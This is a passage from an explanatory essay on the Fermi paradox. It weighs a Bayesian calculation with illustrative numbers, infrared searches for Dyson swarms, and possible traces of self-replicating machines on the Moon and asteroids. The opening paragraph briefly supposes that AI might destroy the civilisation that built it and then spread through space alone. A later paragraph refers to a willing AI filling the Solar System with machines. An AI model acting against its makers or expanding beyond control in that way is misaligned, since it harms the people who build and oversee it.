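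The astronomer Michael Garrett suggested in 2024 that AI might destroy technological civilisations before they settle other planets. That would explain the absence of living visitors better than the absence of machines, because an AI that could destroy its makers might then spread through space by itself.

### A calculation with made-up numbers

Let n be the number of other civilisations that arose early enough for their machines to have reached us. Let s be the chance that any one of them released machines that spread and that we would have noticed. If the civilisations acted independently, the chance of seeing nothing is

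P(silence) = (1 − s)^n

When s is small, this depends almost entirely on the product n × s. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability of each possibility: multiply its old probability by the chance of silence, and scale the results so that they add up to 100 per cent. The table starts with four possibilities that are equally likely:

| Civilisations | n | s | Chance of silence | Probability before | Probability after |
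|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, often expand | 1,000 | 0.1 | 2 × 10^-46 | 25% | Almost 0 |
| Common, seldom expand | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 90% | 25% | 32% |
| Rare, often expand | 1 | 0.1 | 90% | 25% | 32% |
| Rare, seldom expand | 1 | 0.0001 | 99.99% | 25% | 36% |

The absence of visible machine civilisations practically rules out a galaxy full of expanding ones. But we can't tell from it whether civilisations are common and seldom expand or are rare and often expand, because the number of civilisations (n) multiplied by the share that expand (s) can be 0.1 in both cases.

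Evidence about which factor is small has to come from elsewhere, and there is little so far. Ellery cites data that imply nearly 300 million habitable planets around Sun-like stars in the Galaxy, so a shortage of planets is unlikely to explain the absence. Tipler cites the biologist Francisco Ayala's estimate that the probability of intelligence evolving on a planet with single-celled life is below 10^-1,000,000. That estimate depends heavily on how many evolutionary routes could lead to intelligence, which nobody knows.

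The strength of the conclusion also depends on how well people have searched. If they would miss 99 of every 100 expansions, s in the top row falls to 0.001, the chance of silence rises to 37 per cent, and common, expanding civilisations still have a probability of 11 per cent.

### Infrared searches for Dyson swarms

A Dyson swarm at 200 to 400 K would shine most brightly at infrared wavelengths of about 10 to 20 micrometres. Warm dust around young stars and red giants does too, so it can be mistaken for a swarm.

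In 2009, the physicist Richard Carrigan published a search of the 250,000-source catalogue from IRAS, an infrared satellite that had scanned 96 per cent of the sky. The data could reveal a swarm as luminous as the Sun up to about 1,000 light years away, a region with around a million Sun-like stars. After he excluded known types of dusty star, very few candidates remained, all ambiguous.

Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University in Sweden, looked for partial swarms. In 2024, Matías Suazo and colleagues examined about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light years and found seven with more infrared light than they could easily explain. All seven were red dwarfs, which are small, cool stars. Tongtian Ren and colleagues soon found radio sources very close to three of them in the sky. These are probably distant, dusty galaxies that lie behind the stars and supply the extra infrared.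 Sharper radio images of one source, published in 2025, supported this explanation.

Other astronomers have searched whole galaxies. In 2015, Roger Griffith and colleagues reported that none of about 100,000 galaxies had more than 85 per cent of its starlight turned into infrared. The share could be above half in fifty of them, but dust in galaxies that are rapidly forming stars can have the same effect.

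These results are strong evidence against machines that surround every star they reach, because the Sun's neighbours would have swarms too. They are much weaker evidence against civilisations that stay at home. Even if all seven candidates are false and the Hephaistos search would have caught every swarm in its sample, finding none among five million stars still allows, at 95 per cent confidence, swarms around up to one star in 1.7 million. That would be up to 60,000 swarms in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The surveys would also miss very cold swarms and civilisations that had shut down to wait for a colder universe.

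### Traces on the Moon and in the asteroid belt

Visiting machines might have left traces in the Solar System without building a swarm. In his 2025 paper, Ellery expects a self-replicating factory to leave very little on asteroids, because it must recycle nearly everything, including worn-out machines. The clays it might produce also form naturally, and mining scars would be hard to tell from collision damage. Porcelain would be one exception, which a factory might use as electrical insulation if it had no plastics. If Ellery is right, the lack of debris in the asteroid belt is much weaker evidence than Tipler thought.

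Ellery thinks the Moon is a better place to look. He imagines visitors who build 1.5 million factories there in six and a half years and power them with nuclear reactors fuelled by lunar thorium. The waste would contain neodymium-144 and barium-137, so an odd ratio of thorium to either one could reveal an ancient reactor. Scientists discovered a natural reactor at Oklo in Gabon in a similar way, after noticing that its uranium contained too little of one isotope.

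Ellery expects the factories to leave a widespread signature, but judging by his own figures, it would be easy to miss. The factories would burn almost 4,000 tonnes of thorium a year, so even after a thousand years they would have used less than a millionth of the about 10^13 tonnes in the Moon's crust. Investigators would probably have to find a place where the waste was concentrated.

His most speculative proposal is that machines buried a gift beside metal-rich asteroid material on the Moon, to compensate for what they took. Only a species advanced enough to mine there would find it. The proposal assumes a lot about the machines' sense of fairness, and finding nothing would hardly count against it, because the gift could be deeper or somewhere else.

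Searches of the Solar System have covered much less than the phrase "no evidence" suggests. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has photographed the Moon in enough detail to show objects half a metre across. There are too many pictures for people to inspect closely, so researchers are testing software that flags anything unusual. In one trial it picked out the Apollo 15 lander. But small impacts destroy or bury equipment on the surface, typically within 40 to 80 million years and within about 300 million at most. The pictures can therefore show only equipment that arrived during, at most, the last 7 per cent of the Moon's history.

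| Search | How much it covers | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Carrigan, Sun-like stars | About 1 in 100,000 of the Galaxy's stars | Very cold swarms, or any that look like dusty stars |
| Project Hephaistos | At most 1 in 20,000 of the Galaxy's stars | Swarms that catch less than about a tenth of the light |
| Griffith and colleagues | About 100,000 galaxies | Machines that use less than half of a galaxy's starlight |
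| Photographs of the Moon | Nearly all of the surface | Buried objects, and equipment that impacts have destroyed |
| Close-up photographs of asteroids | About 20 of more than a million known asteroids | Almost anything on the rest |

### What silence says about machines from Earth

Whether machines built on Earth will spread into space depends on how likely a technological civilisation is to expand, not on how often such civilisations arise, because one already exists here. In the made-up example, the probability that civilisations often expand falls from 50 to 32 per cent, but the size of the fall depends on how common people think civilisations are. Anyone certain that they are common should conclude that they almost never expand. For anyone certain that they are rare, the probability falls only from 50 to 47 per cent.

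Tipler's conclusion that we are alone in the Galaxy therefore barely weakens the case for expansion from Earth. Sagan's belief in many civilisations would weaken it much more, though the effect depends on what holds them back. If self-replication is too difficult for anyone, machines from Earth will fail too. But people would still have to decide whether to build them if other civilisations have held back out of caution.

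Schmidhuber's selection argument is hard to reconcile with the absence of visible machine civilisations unless civilisations are rare or ours is among the first. If one willing AI in a thousand is enough to fill the Solar System with machines, one willing civilisation in a thousand should have been enough to fill the Galaxy already.

The absence of visible machine civilisations is much weaker evidence against industry that stays within one planetary system. A trillion factories in the asteroid belt, each using 1.7 megawatts, would release less than a 200-millionth of the Sun's output as heat. That heat would be about 20 million times too faint for Project Hephaistos to have detected around another star.
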